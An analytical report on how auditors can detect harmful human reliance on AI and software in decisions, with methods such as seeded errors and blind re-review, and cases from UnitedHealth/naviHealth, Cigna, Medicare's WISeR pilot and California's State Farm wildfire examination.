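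A reviewer with plenty of time might also miss an error, so a missed error doesn't always indicate harmful reliance. To measure the effect of caseload, the auditor can randomly assign some reviewers to a lighter one and give both groups the same seeded cases. If reviewers catch 5% of the errors with the normal caseload and 60% with the lighter one, the caseload accounts for the 55-percentage-point difference. The lighter caseload should start some weeks before the test, because Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people can keep working quickly after the pressure has gone.

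What the test measures also depends on which groups the auditor compares. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult error-free AI suggestions, and the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower, even though using the AI was optional and only about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Because no group worked without AI, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The result still suggests that a training certificate is weak evidence that reviewers will catch errors.

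### Deciding the same cases again

For a blind re-review, the auditor draws a random sample of accepted outputs and restores each file to its state on the day of the decision by removing any later evidence. The auditor also removes the AI's output, the first decision and the reviewer's name. A second reviewer then decides the case with enough time to read everything. Hiding the AI's output is essential because it can sway the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that when the AI had low confidence and gave a wrong answer, people who saw that answer adopted it more often than not. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) similarly has a second examiner review firearms evidence without knowing what the first one found.

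If a random sample of 300 accepted outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which says that when a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit of the error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit may still allow a lot of harm, because a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions a year for a deployer that accepts a million outputs.

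Re-reviewing accepted outputs can distinguish office A from office B, which had identical override rates in the previous section. About 1% of accepted outputs were wrong in office A and nearly 18% in office B, so a sample of 300 from each office would contain about 3 errors for A and 53 for B.

The second reviewers should be at least as qualified as the first, and should come from outside the team and not be subject to its targets. Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they share. Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed about half of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students did no better. Accepted outputs may also contain few errors, so the auditor should mix in overridden cases and known errors to keep the second reviewers alert.

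Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree with 15 of 300 correct decisions. A third expert should therefore read both answers without knowing whose they are, and judge whether each is clearly wrong, defensible or impossible to assess from the file. Only first decisions judged clearly wrong should count as errors. Giving some files to two second reviewers independently also shows how often competent people disagree when no AI is involved.

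Some disagreements are about standards rather than facts. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, but people can still disagree about whether the result is unfair. The deployer should commit to a standard before the re-review starts, so that it can't choose one afterwards to excuse the results.

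An auditor can also compare each reviewer's decisions with and without AI, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathology experts. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold for the share of tumour cells. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38. A deployer could have reviewers decide closed cases alone and then, some weeks later, with the AI's output. Some reviewers would change their decisions even without AI, so a comparison group should decide the cases twice without it.

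### Comparing teams before and after a change

When a deployer introduces a target, cuts staff or changes an override rule without changing the model, the auditor can check whether reviewers then agree with the AI more often. Suppose agreement rises from 90% to 96% in teams with a new target, and from 90% to 92% in teams without one. The target probably accounts for about four percentage points of the rise. Greater agreement could be an improvement, so the auditor also needs to measure the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If that share falls from 60% to 35% in the teams with the target, and from 60% to 55% in the others, the target probably lowered detection by about 20 percentage points.

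Without a comparison group, a change in reviewers' performance usually has several plausible explanations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a study of colonoscopies by doctors working without AI. The share of these procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced AI for other procedures. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort or seen different patients.

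Results can be biased even with a comparison group. Managers may give a new target first to teams that were already struggling, or experienced staff may leave because of it. Teams without the target may hear about it and speed up, which would hide part of its effect. The auditor should check that the two groups followed similar trends for several months before the target was introduced. The provider might also have updated the model without notice, so the auditor should run the same old cases through it before and after the target takes effect and compare the outputs.

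Reviewers may also do better on later tests because of the earlier ones. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied found more of the fake threats over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Both groups of teams should therefore receive the same new seeded cases at the same time.

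Seeded cases can also show how workload affects the same reviewers during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study that did this with fake threats. When workload was high, screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster.

### An examination from start to finish

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether human oversight satisfies the EU's AI Act. A checklist covers, for example, whether staff have learned about automation bias and have a button to stop the system. An empirical test measures whether staff notice errors and override them correctly. Tests take more time and expertise, and their results may not apply elsewhere, but oversight can pass a checklist without working. The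 paper suggests combining the two, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

That would miss some bad deployers, because the rushed office could satisfy every item on such a checklist. Auditors should also test deployers whose reviewers have heavy caseloads or face penalties for overriding the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an oversight framework that Langer co-wrote, lists among the risks errors that reviewers miss because of volume and lack of time. Testing a few deployers at random would also be sensible.

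Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a deployer could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, set the pass mark and decide how to treat doubtful cases before the test begins. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), so European regulators have some time to prepare.

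An auditor could start examining the rushed office by reading its targets, bonus plans, rosters, training records and override rules. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the law's oversight requirements to similar checks, such as whether an organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and keeps a record of decisions. The office's documents would show what managers asked for, including the caseload of two hundred files a day and perhaps the rule about written explanations, but not what reviewers did.

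Next, the auditor checks the logs for a random past week. The logs might show that reviewers approved most files within seconds and never opened the attachments, but they would not show whether any of the approvals were wrong.

The auditor can use confidential interviews to explain what they found in the logs. They should choose whom to interview and speak to them away from their supervisors. Reviewers may describe unwritten rules and how supervisors enforce them, for example by reading out the names of people who override often. Reviewers may also know which errors everyone lets through, which the auditor can use to design seeded cases. A few interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and reviewers can't report errors they never noticed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the fault.

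The auditor should begin with a blind re-review of past decisions, because nobody can change those in response to the examination. The auditor should then give reviewers cases with planted errors, under normal and lighter caseloads. If reviewers take much longer per file than they did in the earlier logs, the results show what they can do rather than what they usually do. Together, the tests can establish how many errors reviewers miss and how much of this is due to their caseload. They provide little information about rare errors that were neither planted nor in the re-reviewed sample.

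The auditor should report the numbers and the conditions, for example that reviewers caught 3 of 60 seeded errors with their normal caseload and 36 of 60 with a lighter one. The auditor should not claim that automation bias decided a particular applicant's case, because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, that is very hard to establish. But if the re-review finds that the office wrongly refused someone, the office should correct that decision whatever caused the error.

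### Cost, trust and privacy

Re-reviewing 300 decisions at 12 minutes a file takes 60 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. If each seeded case takes two hours to build and check, 60 of them take another 120 hours. The total is about five weeks of one expert's time, which a large insurer could easily afford but a small lender might not. Regulators or trade associations could share the cost by building a common library of seeded cases. They would have to keep replacing the cases, since fake threats became easier for screeners at Buser's airport even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

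Staff may see secret tests as a trap, so the deployer can tell them that tests take place without revealing which cases are tests. Airport screeners know about the fake threats, and their scores still predict how well they find real ones. In an ordinary proficiency test, by contrast, analysts know which cases are the test, as the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) points out.

A more serious objection is that an employer could punish reviewers for errors caused by the caseload it gave them. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Giving managers only team results, as with the logs, would prevent this. Most reviewers will have seen too few seeded cases for a reliable individual score anyway.

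Deployers also have a reason to make the tests easy if the results become public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers report the share of deliberately seeded flaws that their reviewers miss. A company that builds its own test cases could lower this figure by planting obvious flaws, so an outside auditor should build the cases or at least choose which ones to use.

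Re-review also lets more people read applicants' private files. The auditor can limit this by using second reviewers who already have permission to read such files, keeping the files on the deployer's system, and removing names where the decision doesn't depend on them. Using fictitious applicants for seeded cases avoids most of the problem, as long as the details couldn't identify a real person.

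## What did health insurers' internal targets and review times show?

Two American health insurers were suspected of harmful reliance on software because of how they managed their staff, not because anyone had tested the software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reportedly told employees to keep patients' nursing-home stays close to the length a computer predicted. Cigna's doctors allegedly refused claims at about one a second. Nobody seems to have published a seeded test or a blind re-review at either company, so the evidence is mostly targets, review times and refusal rates.

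### A target tied to a prediction

naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage patients after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) summarises an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet, which obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. In 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling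 behind on the paperwork for her daily caseload.

For a projected stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about five. The target therefore left almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, and a little more if it applied to a coordinator's average. Under the 1% target, a coordinator with 50 patients, each projected to stay 20 days, could go over by 10 days in total. If one patient caught pneumonia and stayed two extra weeks, the coordinator would have to get others out early to meet the target. Lynch told STAT that the tool did not account for such complications.

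The target penalised coordinators for departing from the prediction, whether or not it was right. None of the earlier experiments tested such a penalty. A training document also told coordinators how to respond when nurses argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, and the document added: "Why would this patient be any different?" That is a good question for a reviewer to ask, but the document offered it as a rebuttal to the nurses.

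UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps families and carers prepare for what a patient will need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

### Who decides, and who decides what they see

UnitedHealth Group has since described the process in more detail in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays. They may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot establish that a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These directors are physicians, and the company says they decide without relying on nH Predict. The tool helps set the date of the coordinator's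 next review, but the coordinator has the final say on the schedule.

Staff who assessed requests for admission also used to run an nH Predict report whenever they referred a case to a medical director. naviHealth ended this practice in May 2023, two months after STAT's first article on the tool and in the same month a Senate inquiry began. The company gave no reason for the change in its statement.

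If this account is accurate, the software never refused anyone, but coordinators could still have relied on it harmfully because they choose which cases the medical directors see. Suppose 1,000 patients reach their predicted discharge date. Coordinators approve more days for 900 and refer 100 to the medical directors, who wrongly refuse 10% of them, or 10 patients. Then the company introduces a target, and coordinators refer 300. If the medical directors are as careful as before, they wrongly refuse 30. These numbers are invented, and the extra referrals might be easier cases, but an auditor who examined only the medical directors could find nothing wrong even though wrong refusals had tripled.

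UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that the medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused, but the reported target applied to the coordinators. An auditor should therefore follow a case from the first person who sees the AI's output and ask about targets at every step.

### Why the 90% error rate is disputed

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth claims that the nH Predict tool has an error rate of 90%. Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that this figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint in a similar suit against Humana, which also used the tool, repeats the figure "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but cannot yet prove (Barrows and Hagood, *Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

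Like any reversal rate, the figure is weak evidence about refusals that nobody challenged. The complaint against Humana also states that patients appeal only about 0.2% of refusals, but that number comes from insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. KFF found that 11.5% of refused requests in Medicare Advantage were appealed in 2024.

Appeals can also mislead in individual cases. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit against UnitedHealth, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for 19 days of therapy, and his family appealed and lost. JoAnne Barrows, who is suing Humana, says it stopped paying after about two weeks, four weeks before she could put weight on her broken leg. She also lost her appeal. Counting reversals would classify both refusals as correct. The count can also be inflated. A former case manager told STAT that her supervisor had her restart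 the review of any patient who won an appeal, so a single patient could win several times.

A more basic problem is that appeal panels do not rule on the number of days nH Predict produces. To measure the tool's accuracy, an auditor would normally compare predicted stays with actual ones, but the target makes this comparison unreliable. If the tool predicts 20 days for a patient who needs 30, and staff end the stay on day 20, the prediction will look perfect in the records. A model audit that used data from 2023 could find nH Predict extremely accurate only because coordinators had to keep stays close to its predictions. The auditor would need data on stays from before the target, or an independent clinical judgement of how long each patient needed.

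### What the Senate obtained

In May 2023 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for documents, and eventually received more than 280,000 pages. The three insurers covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the subcommittee report written by staff of the Democratic majority, focuses on post-acute care, or care in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and similar places after a hospital stay.

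UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused post-acute requests at about three times their overall refusal rate, and Humana refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

Some of the internal papers describe how automation affected reviewers. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model for authorising care. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the test led to faster handling and more refusals because the model found evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. The explanation in the minutes may be right, since hurried reviewers do miss things, but only an independent re-review of the additional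 refusals could confirm it. In April 2021 the company approved another tool after hearing that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. To judge whether this check was adequate, an auditor would need to know how long reviews still took and which documents the reviewers had stopped reading.

CVS tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that it approved too many cases that the company thought it should refuse, which threatened profits. Later CVS documents called these "Mistake" approvals. In 2019, CVS calculated that refusing requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. In 2022, it shelved a plan to require fewer approvals in advance because it would have lost too much of these savings. An auditor who finds an error rate in a deployer's records should therefore check whether it includes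 wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of this care. The Subcommittee had not established how far Humana used predictive software to refuse requests. The rise after training is a good reason to examine how insurers instruct their staff. But a rising refusal rate is not in itself evidence that an insurer relies on AI, because training could have the same effect.

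UnitedHealthcare's figures have other limitations. The rise coincided with several attempts at automation, but nobody compared reviewers who had the new tools with those who didn't. The starting point may also have been unusually low, since Humana relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic and UnitedHealthcare may have done the same. The rates cover requests made before care began, while naviHealth's target applied to how long patients stayed afterwards. The two are often quoted together, but the rates are not evidence that the target cut anyone's stay short. The Subcommittee considered the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

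It recommends that Medicare's administrators collect refusal rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. This seems a sensible use of a figure that cannot prove much alone. More recent data would already have triggered such audits. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites new findings by the health department's inspector general. Humana refused 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. Its refusal rate for nursing homes rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% by June 2024.

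In their letters to the three insurers, the two senators also asked how many employees and contractors assess post-acute requests, how many of them are doctors, and how many requests the company handles each year. Dividing requests by reviewers would give a rough caseload. The senators asked how often a patient who wins an appeal then receives another notice ending their coverage, and the answers would test the former case manager's account. They did not ask specifically for performance targets or bonus plans.

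### What the courts have forced out

The suit against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made those decisions instead.

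UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance figures were irrelevant to that question because coordinators cannot refuse coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. In March 2026, its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The company also had to produce training materials, projected savings on post-acute care and its internal AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict. It did not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules.

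The court's order set much the same limits as a deployer audit would, although the court was applying the rules of evidence to a contract dispute, not ruling on how to audit insurers in general. It chose the dates so that the plaintiffs could compare incentives, discipline and refusals before and after July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using the tool. That comparison could be stronger evidence than the targets alone, but naviHealth took over the work at the same time, and other practices may have changed too.

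As part of UnitedHealth's objections, a personnel director estimated that collecting the files of naviHealth's 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, because the records are spread over three databases. She also said that the files generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands, and often record a dismissal only as voluntary or involuntary. An auditor could therefore search every file without finding that a supervisor had threatened someone over a target. Interviews with former employees, which gave STAT much of its story, may be faster and more informative.

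By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages. The court gave it until the end of April to deliver tens of thousands more documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*), then extended the deadline slightly (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*). Parties usually exchange such material privately, so most of it will stay out of public view unless someone files it in court.

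The case has not reached its central question. In August the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The two sides were arguing over UnitedHealth's Medicare bids and whether it could add a defence based on the government's approval of its prices. The Humana suit, which alleges the same 1% target, was also unresolved in late September, according to Potter.

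### One claim a second

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, revealed Cigna's PxDx system in 2023. Patients then sued in California and Connecticut. Healthcare Dive reported that year that the California plaintiffs accuse Cigna of using PxDx to refuse claims in bulk without reviewing each one. According to the complaint, Cigna's doctors could refuse claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna denies wrongdoing and says PxDx is simple automated matching, not AI. It was still fighting the California case in late September 2026.

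One claim a second is 3,600 claims an hour. This is an average, because the doctors allegedly worked in batches, and a doctor may have paused over some claims. But nobody could open and read medical records nearly that fast. This makes the evidence stronger than naviHealth's target, which may not have changed what coordinators did. If the allegation is right, the doctors' signatures added no medical judgement to most of these decisions.

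The decisions may still have been correct. Suppose a plan pays for a scan only for certain diagnoses, and the software picks out 1,000 claims with other diagnosis codes. The plan does not cover the scan in 950 of them, but in the other 50 the clinic typed the wrong code or the patient's notes describe a condition that qualifies. A doctor who read all the notes could prevent up to 50 wrong refusals, but at ten minutes a file this would take about 167 hours. An insurer might reasonably prefer to let the software refuse the claims and make it easy for clinics to correct their codes. It should then tell patients that no doctor read their file. A blind re-review of a few hundred refusals would show how many a doctor would have changed.

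Cigna's point that PxDx is not AI may matter in court or under a law that covers only AI, but it matters less to an auditor checking for harmful reliance. A doctor who approves a wrong denial in a second does the same damage whether the denial came from a neural network or a list of codes, and the auditor would ask for the same logs in both cases.

### Who found the evidence first

Reporters found the evidence in both cases. STAT learned of the naviHealth target from former employees and leaked papers, and litigants and senators later used legal powers to obtain more evidence. No routine inspection seems to have uncovered either practice first, although state insurance examiners can demand many internal records. The federal inspector general had found wrongful refusals by having experts reread a sample of files. But that sample came from June 2019, just before naviHealth started managing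 UnitedHealthcare's patients, so the review could not have revealed the target.

The 3% target became public because employees were willing to talk and somebody had kept the documents. Leaks are an unreliable way to discover performance targets, and the public record does not show whether other insurers had similar ones. A regulator with the right to request the coordinators' appraisal criteria could have learned of the target in 2022.

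### A payment rule that anyone could read

The incentive in Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot was visible from the start. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. People on traditional Medicare in those states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including some steroid injections and back operations. Six private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI.

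Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies can earn a share of what Medicare saves. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". As safeguards, a human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

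An auditor could have estimated the strength of the second safeguard before the pilot began. Suppose a company earns $100 from a wrong refusal. If patients appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage in 2024, about 9% of refusals would be reversed, and the company would keep about $91 on average. Even with the loss of payment, wrong refusals stay profitable on average unless every such patient appeals and wins. At a 9% reversal rate, the company would expect to lose money only if it also paid a penalty of more than roughly $1,000 for each reversal. Appeal rates in WISeR may be quite different, and the calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing and the risk of losing the contract. Read literally, the payment rule might also reward a company when delays lead a doctor to give up on a request, and no appeal would correct that.

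The companies' clinicians may not have the same incentives as the companies. With payment terms like these, an auditor should first find out whether the clinicians have targets or bonuses linked to refusals, and how many cases they review in a day.

Problems appeared quickly, and between January and March Medicare's administrators wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns they questioned. The regulator acted much faster than in the naviHealth case, probably because it was also the customer and could see the work arriving late. The public learned of the letters only in October, through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals, and reports of harm to patients, in about 1,000 pages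 that the group had obtained earlier. Doctors and patients give a similar account in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The foundation opposes the secrecy around the programme, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, so we can't tell from either source how common the problems are.

In the first study of the pilot, Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with others over the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that they found use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data were not limited to people on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

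Medicare chose these procedures because doctors often perform them with little benefit, and the programme was meant to reduce their use. But the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Reviewers could have produced a 20% drop by turning down only useless procedures or by turning down requests at random. To distinguish between these explanations, independent clinicians would have to re-review a random sample of requests, including those that doctors withdrew or never resubmitted.

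## Do insurance market-conduct examinations look at staffing and targets?

In the United States, states regulate most insurance, and each state's insurance department can inspect an insurer's internal records. A financial examination checks whether the insurer has enough money to pay future claims. A market-conduct examination checks how it treats customers, for example whether it pays promptly and explains its refusals. Market-conduct examiners already read claim files, staff notes and internal guidelines, so they could easily ask for caseloads and bonus plans too. In a recent California examination, examiners documented hundreds of claim-handling failures but published almost nothing about the working conditions of the staff who handled the claims.

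### How California examined State Farm's wildfire claims

After the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County in January 2025, customers of State Farm General filed about 11,300 residential claims, nearly a third of the total for all insurers. Many later complained to the California Department of Insurance, and survivors' groups described wider problems, such as constant changes of adjuster (the employee who investigates a claim and works out what the insurer should pay). In response, the state's insurance commissioner ordered an examination. It covered ordinary claims handling, not AI, but examiners would probably follow much the same steps for AI-assisted claims.

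California's insurance code lets the state's Department of Insurance carry out market-conduct examinations. According to the department's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026), examiners reviewed State Farm's guidelines, procedures and forms, the complaints the department had received, and a sample of claim files. State Farm supplied lists of its claims, and the examiners drew files at random from four groups.

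| Group | Alleged violations | Files read | Claims in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open claims | 181 | 70 | 3,978 |
| Smoke and ash damage | 134 | 70 | 2,900 |
| Closed claims | 71 | 70 | 5,336 |
| Claims with a complaint made directly to State Farm | 10 | 10 | 87 |

Two general findings brought the total to 398 alleged violations across 114 of the 220 files, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm* (2026). The files with complaints averaged one violation each, about the same as closed claims and far fewer than open ones. Ten files are too few to prove much, but an examiner who read only complaints could have missed the open claims, which had the most violations per file.

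State Farm had to answer each criticism and say how it would correct the problem. Where it disagreed, the examiners printed its answer followed by their own assessment. State law required the department to publish the report, which the commissioner adopted on 1 May 2026, nine months after the end of the period it covered. The department called the investigation expedited. An AI provider could update a claims model several times in nine months, so examiners of AI-assisted claims would need to know which version produced each recommendation.

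Like a blind re-review, this procedure has outsiders read a random sample of complete files, but the examiners could see what State Farm had decided and mainly checked whether it had followed the rules. A third of the alleged violations concerned status letters, notices of the time limit for suing and fraud warnings that were late, missing or wrong. Other violations cost customers money. For example, State Farm paid one customer $491.40 for 1,100 miles of driving only after the examiners raised it. The examination recovered a total of $41,914.90, or about $190 per file. A count of violations is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong, and examiners who want to measure harmful reliance would have to record wrong decisions separately.

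### Isolated errors or a general practice?

State Farm accepted most of the individual findings but repeatedly described them as "file-specific errors" or oversights by claim handlers. It argued that they did not amount to a general business practice and so did not break the state's law on unfair practices. An auditor of working conditions faces a similar question about whether mistakes are isolated or part of a pattern. Retraining may be the remedy if a few employees made unrelated mistakes, but if many made the same one, the cause is more likely to be their instructions, software or workload.

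The examiners read only about 2% of the claims, but a sample that size can still show a general practice, because its precision depends mostly on how many files it contains and how the examiners chose them. If the 220 files were a simple random sample, the true share of claims with violations would probably be between 45% and 58%. This range is only a rough guide, because the examiners took equal numbers of files from groups of different sizes, and some of the groups may overlap. Even so, violations can hardly have been rare. The sample would be too small to judge individual adjusters, because most would probably appear in only a few files.

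Examiners can also learn from repeated mistakes. In at least 12 cases, State Farm refused to pay for environmental testing and cited its "Right to Inspect", a clause that lets the company check whether a property is insurable. A dozen adjusters are unlikely to have misread the same clause independently, so a shared template or instruction seems a better explanation. State Farm agreed that the clause was the wrong basis for a refusal and said it would stop using it, but denied that this was a general practice. Examiners of AI-assisted claims could look for similar patterns, such as one faulty recommendation that many reviewers accepted with the same wording.

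Regulators may also set a tolerance for errors and not infer a general practice if the share of files with errors is below it. With a hypothetical tolerance of 7%, a sample of 220 claim files could include up to 15 with errors, and the examiners found 114.

A tolerance would be less useful for detecting harmful reliance. Suppose an insurer's AI is wrong in 5% of claims and its reviewers approve all its decisions. Examiners would find errors in about 5% of files, and the insurer would pass even though its reviewers had caught none of them. If an update then raised the AI's error rate to 12%, the reviewers would let those errors through as well, and customers would suffer until the next examination. Examiners therefore need to compare how many errors reviewers caught with how many they missed.

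### What the examiners reported about staffing

The examiners came closest to staffing when they looked at changes of adjuster. After a declared emergency, if an insurer assigns three or more adjusters to a home claim within a six-month period, California law requires it to put one adjuster in charge and to give the customer a written status report and a direct way to reach a main contact. The examiners cited 15 failures to meet these requirements, and State Farm accepted 11. Three of the four disputed claims had four or five adjusters, and the other had a team of seven. The company argued that the whole team was the main contact, and the department replied that customers felt they were getting the "run around".

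This law only requires the insurer to keep the customer informed. It does not limit how many adjusters may work on a claim or how many claims an adjuster may have. The examiners could therefore establish that State Farm had broken the rule without finding out why the adjusters kept changing. Some may have resigned, or managers may have moved them to other disasters or divided the work among specialists, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

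Several other findings are consistent with overwork. One file showed no active investigation for 88 days, and another showed no activity by the adjuster for 30 days. In a third, a manager told the adjuster to call the customer and the adjuster didn't. State Farm defended one delay in hiring a hygienist by citing the size of the disaster. But carelessness could leave the same gaps in a file, so the files alone can't show whether workload was responsible.

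The published report contains no figures for claims per adjuster, performance targets or pay. The department reports only the problems it finds, so the examiners may have asked about these and found nothing to criticise. Still, the number of adjusters alone would have let readers calculate the average caseload. State Farm had 3,978 open claims in the period, which would be about 20 per adjuster with a hypothetical staff of 200, or about 80 with a staff of 50.

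The answer would also help the department judge State Farm's remedy. For most of the violations it accepted, the company said it had held team meetings in the last quarter of 2025 to remind staff of the rules. Reminders could help adjusters who had forgotten a deadline, but they would do little for adjusters who didn't have time to write all their letters.

The examiners' access to internal notes is also promising. In one file they found a note in which a manager told an adjuster how to treat a customer's food receipts. In another they found an internal document showing that the customer was owed another $2,500. Examiners with this access could look for notes in which a supervisor tells a reviewer to follow the AI's recommendation, or questions a decision to override it.

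### What a penalty would cost

On 4 May 2026 the department filed an accusation against State Farm, the first step towards a public hearing before an administrative law judge. The department alleges the 398 violations from the examination and 34 more from consumer complaints. After the hearing, the commissioner may impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, or $10,000 if it was wilful. The maximum for all 432 is $2.16 million, or $4.32 million if every violation was wilful. When the department announced the case, no judge had ruled on any of the allegations.

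These penalties depend on how many violations the department alleges and proves. Most of the alleged violations come from a sample, so the penalties do not automatically increase with the number of customers affected. The maximum of $4.32 million is about $382 for each of the 11,300 claims. Assuming an adjuster costs $100,000 a year, it would pay for 43 adjusters for one year. An insurer that saved more than $4.32 million by understaffing could still gain financially after paying the maximum fine, although it would also face legal costs, corrective orders and bad publicity.

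The department also wants State Farm to speed up payments and settle outstanding claims, which may cost the company more than the fine. The commissioner is sponsoring a bill that would double penalties during declared emergencies, require insurers to compensate policyholders, and address delays caused by changes of adjuster. The bill was before a legislative committee in May.

### The NAIC's new questions about AI

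State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes handbooks for examiners and model rules that states can adopt. Its model bulletin on AI describes the governance programme an insurer should have, meaning its controls for making sure it uses AI responsibly. The NAIC has since drafted a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, that examiners can use to ask about these programmes and the systems they cover. Twelve states, including California, Connecticut and Florida, began piloting it in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers separately.

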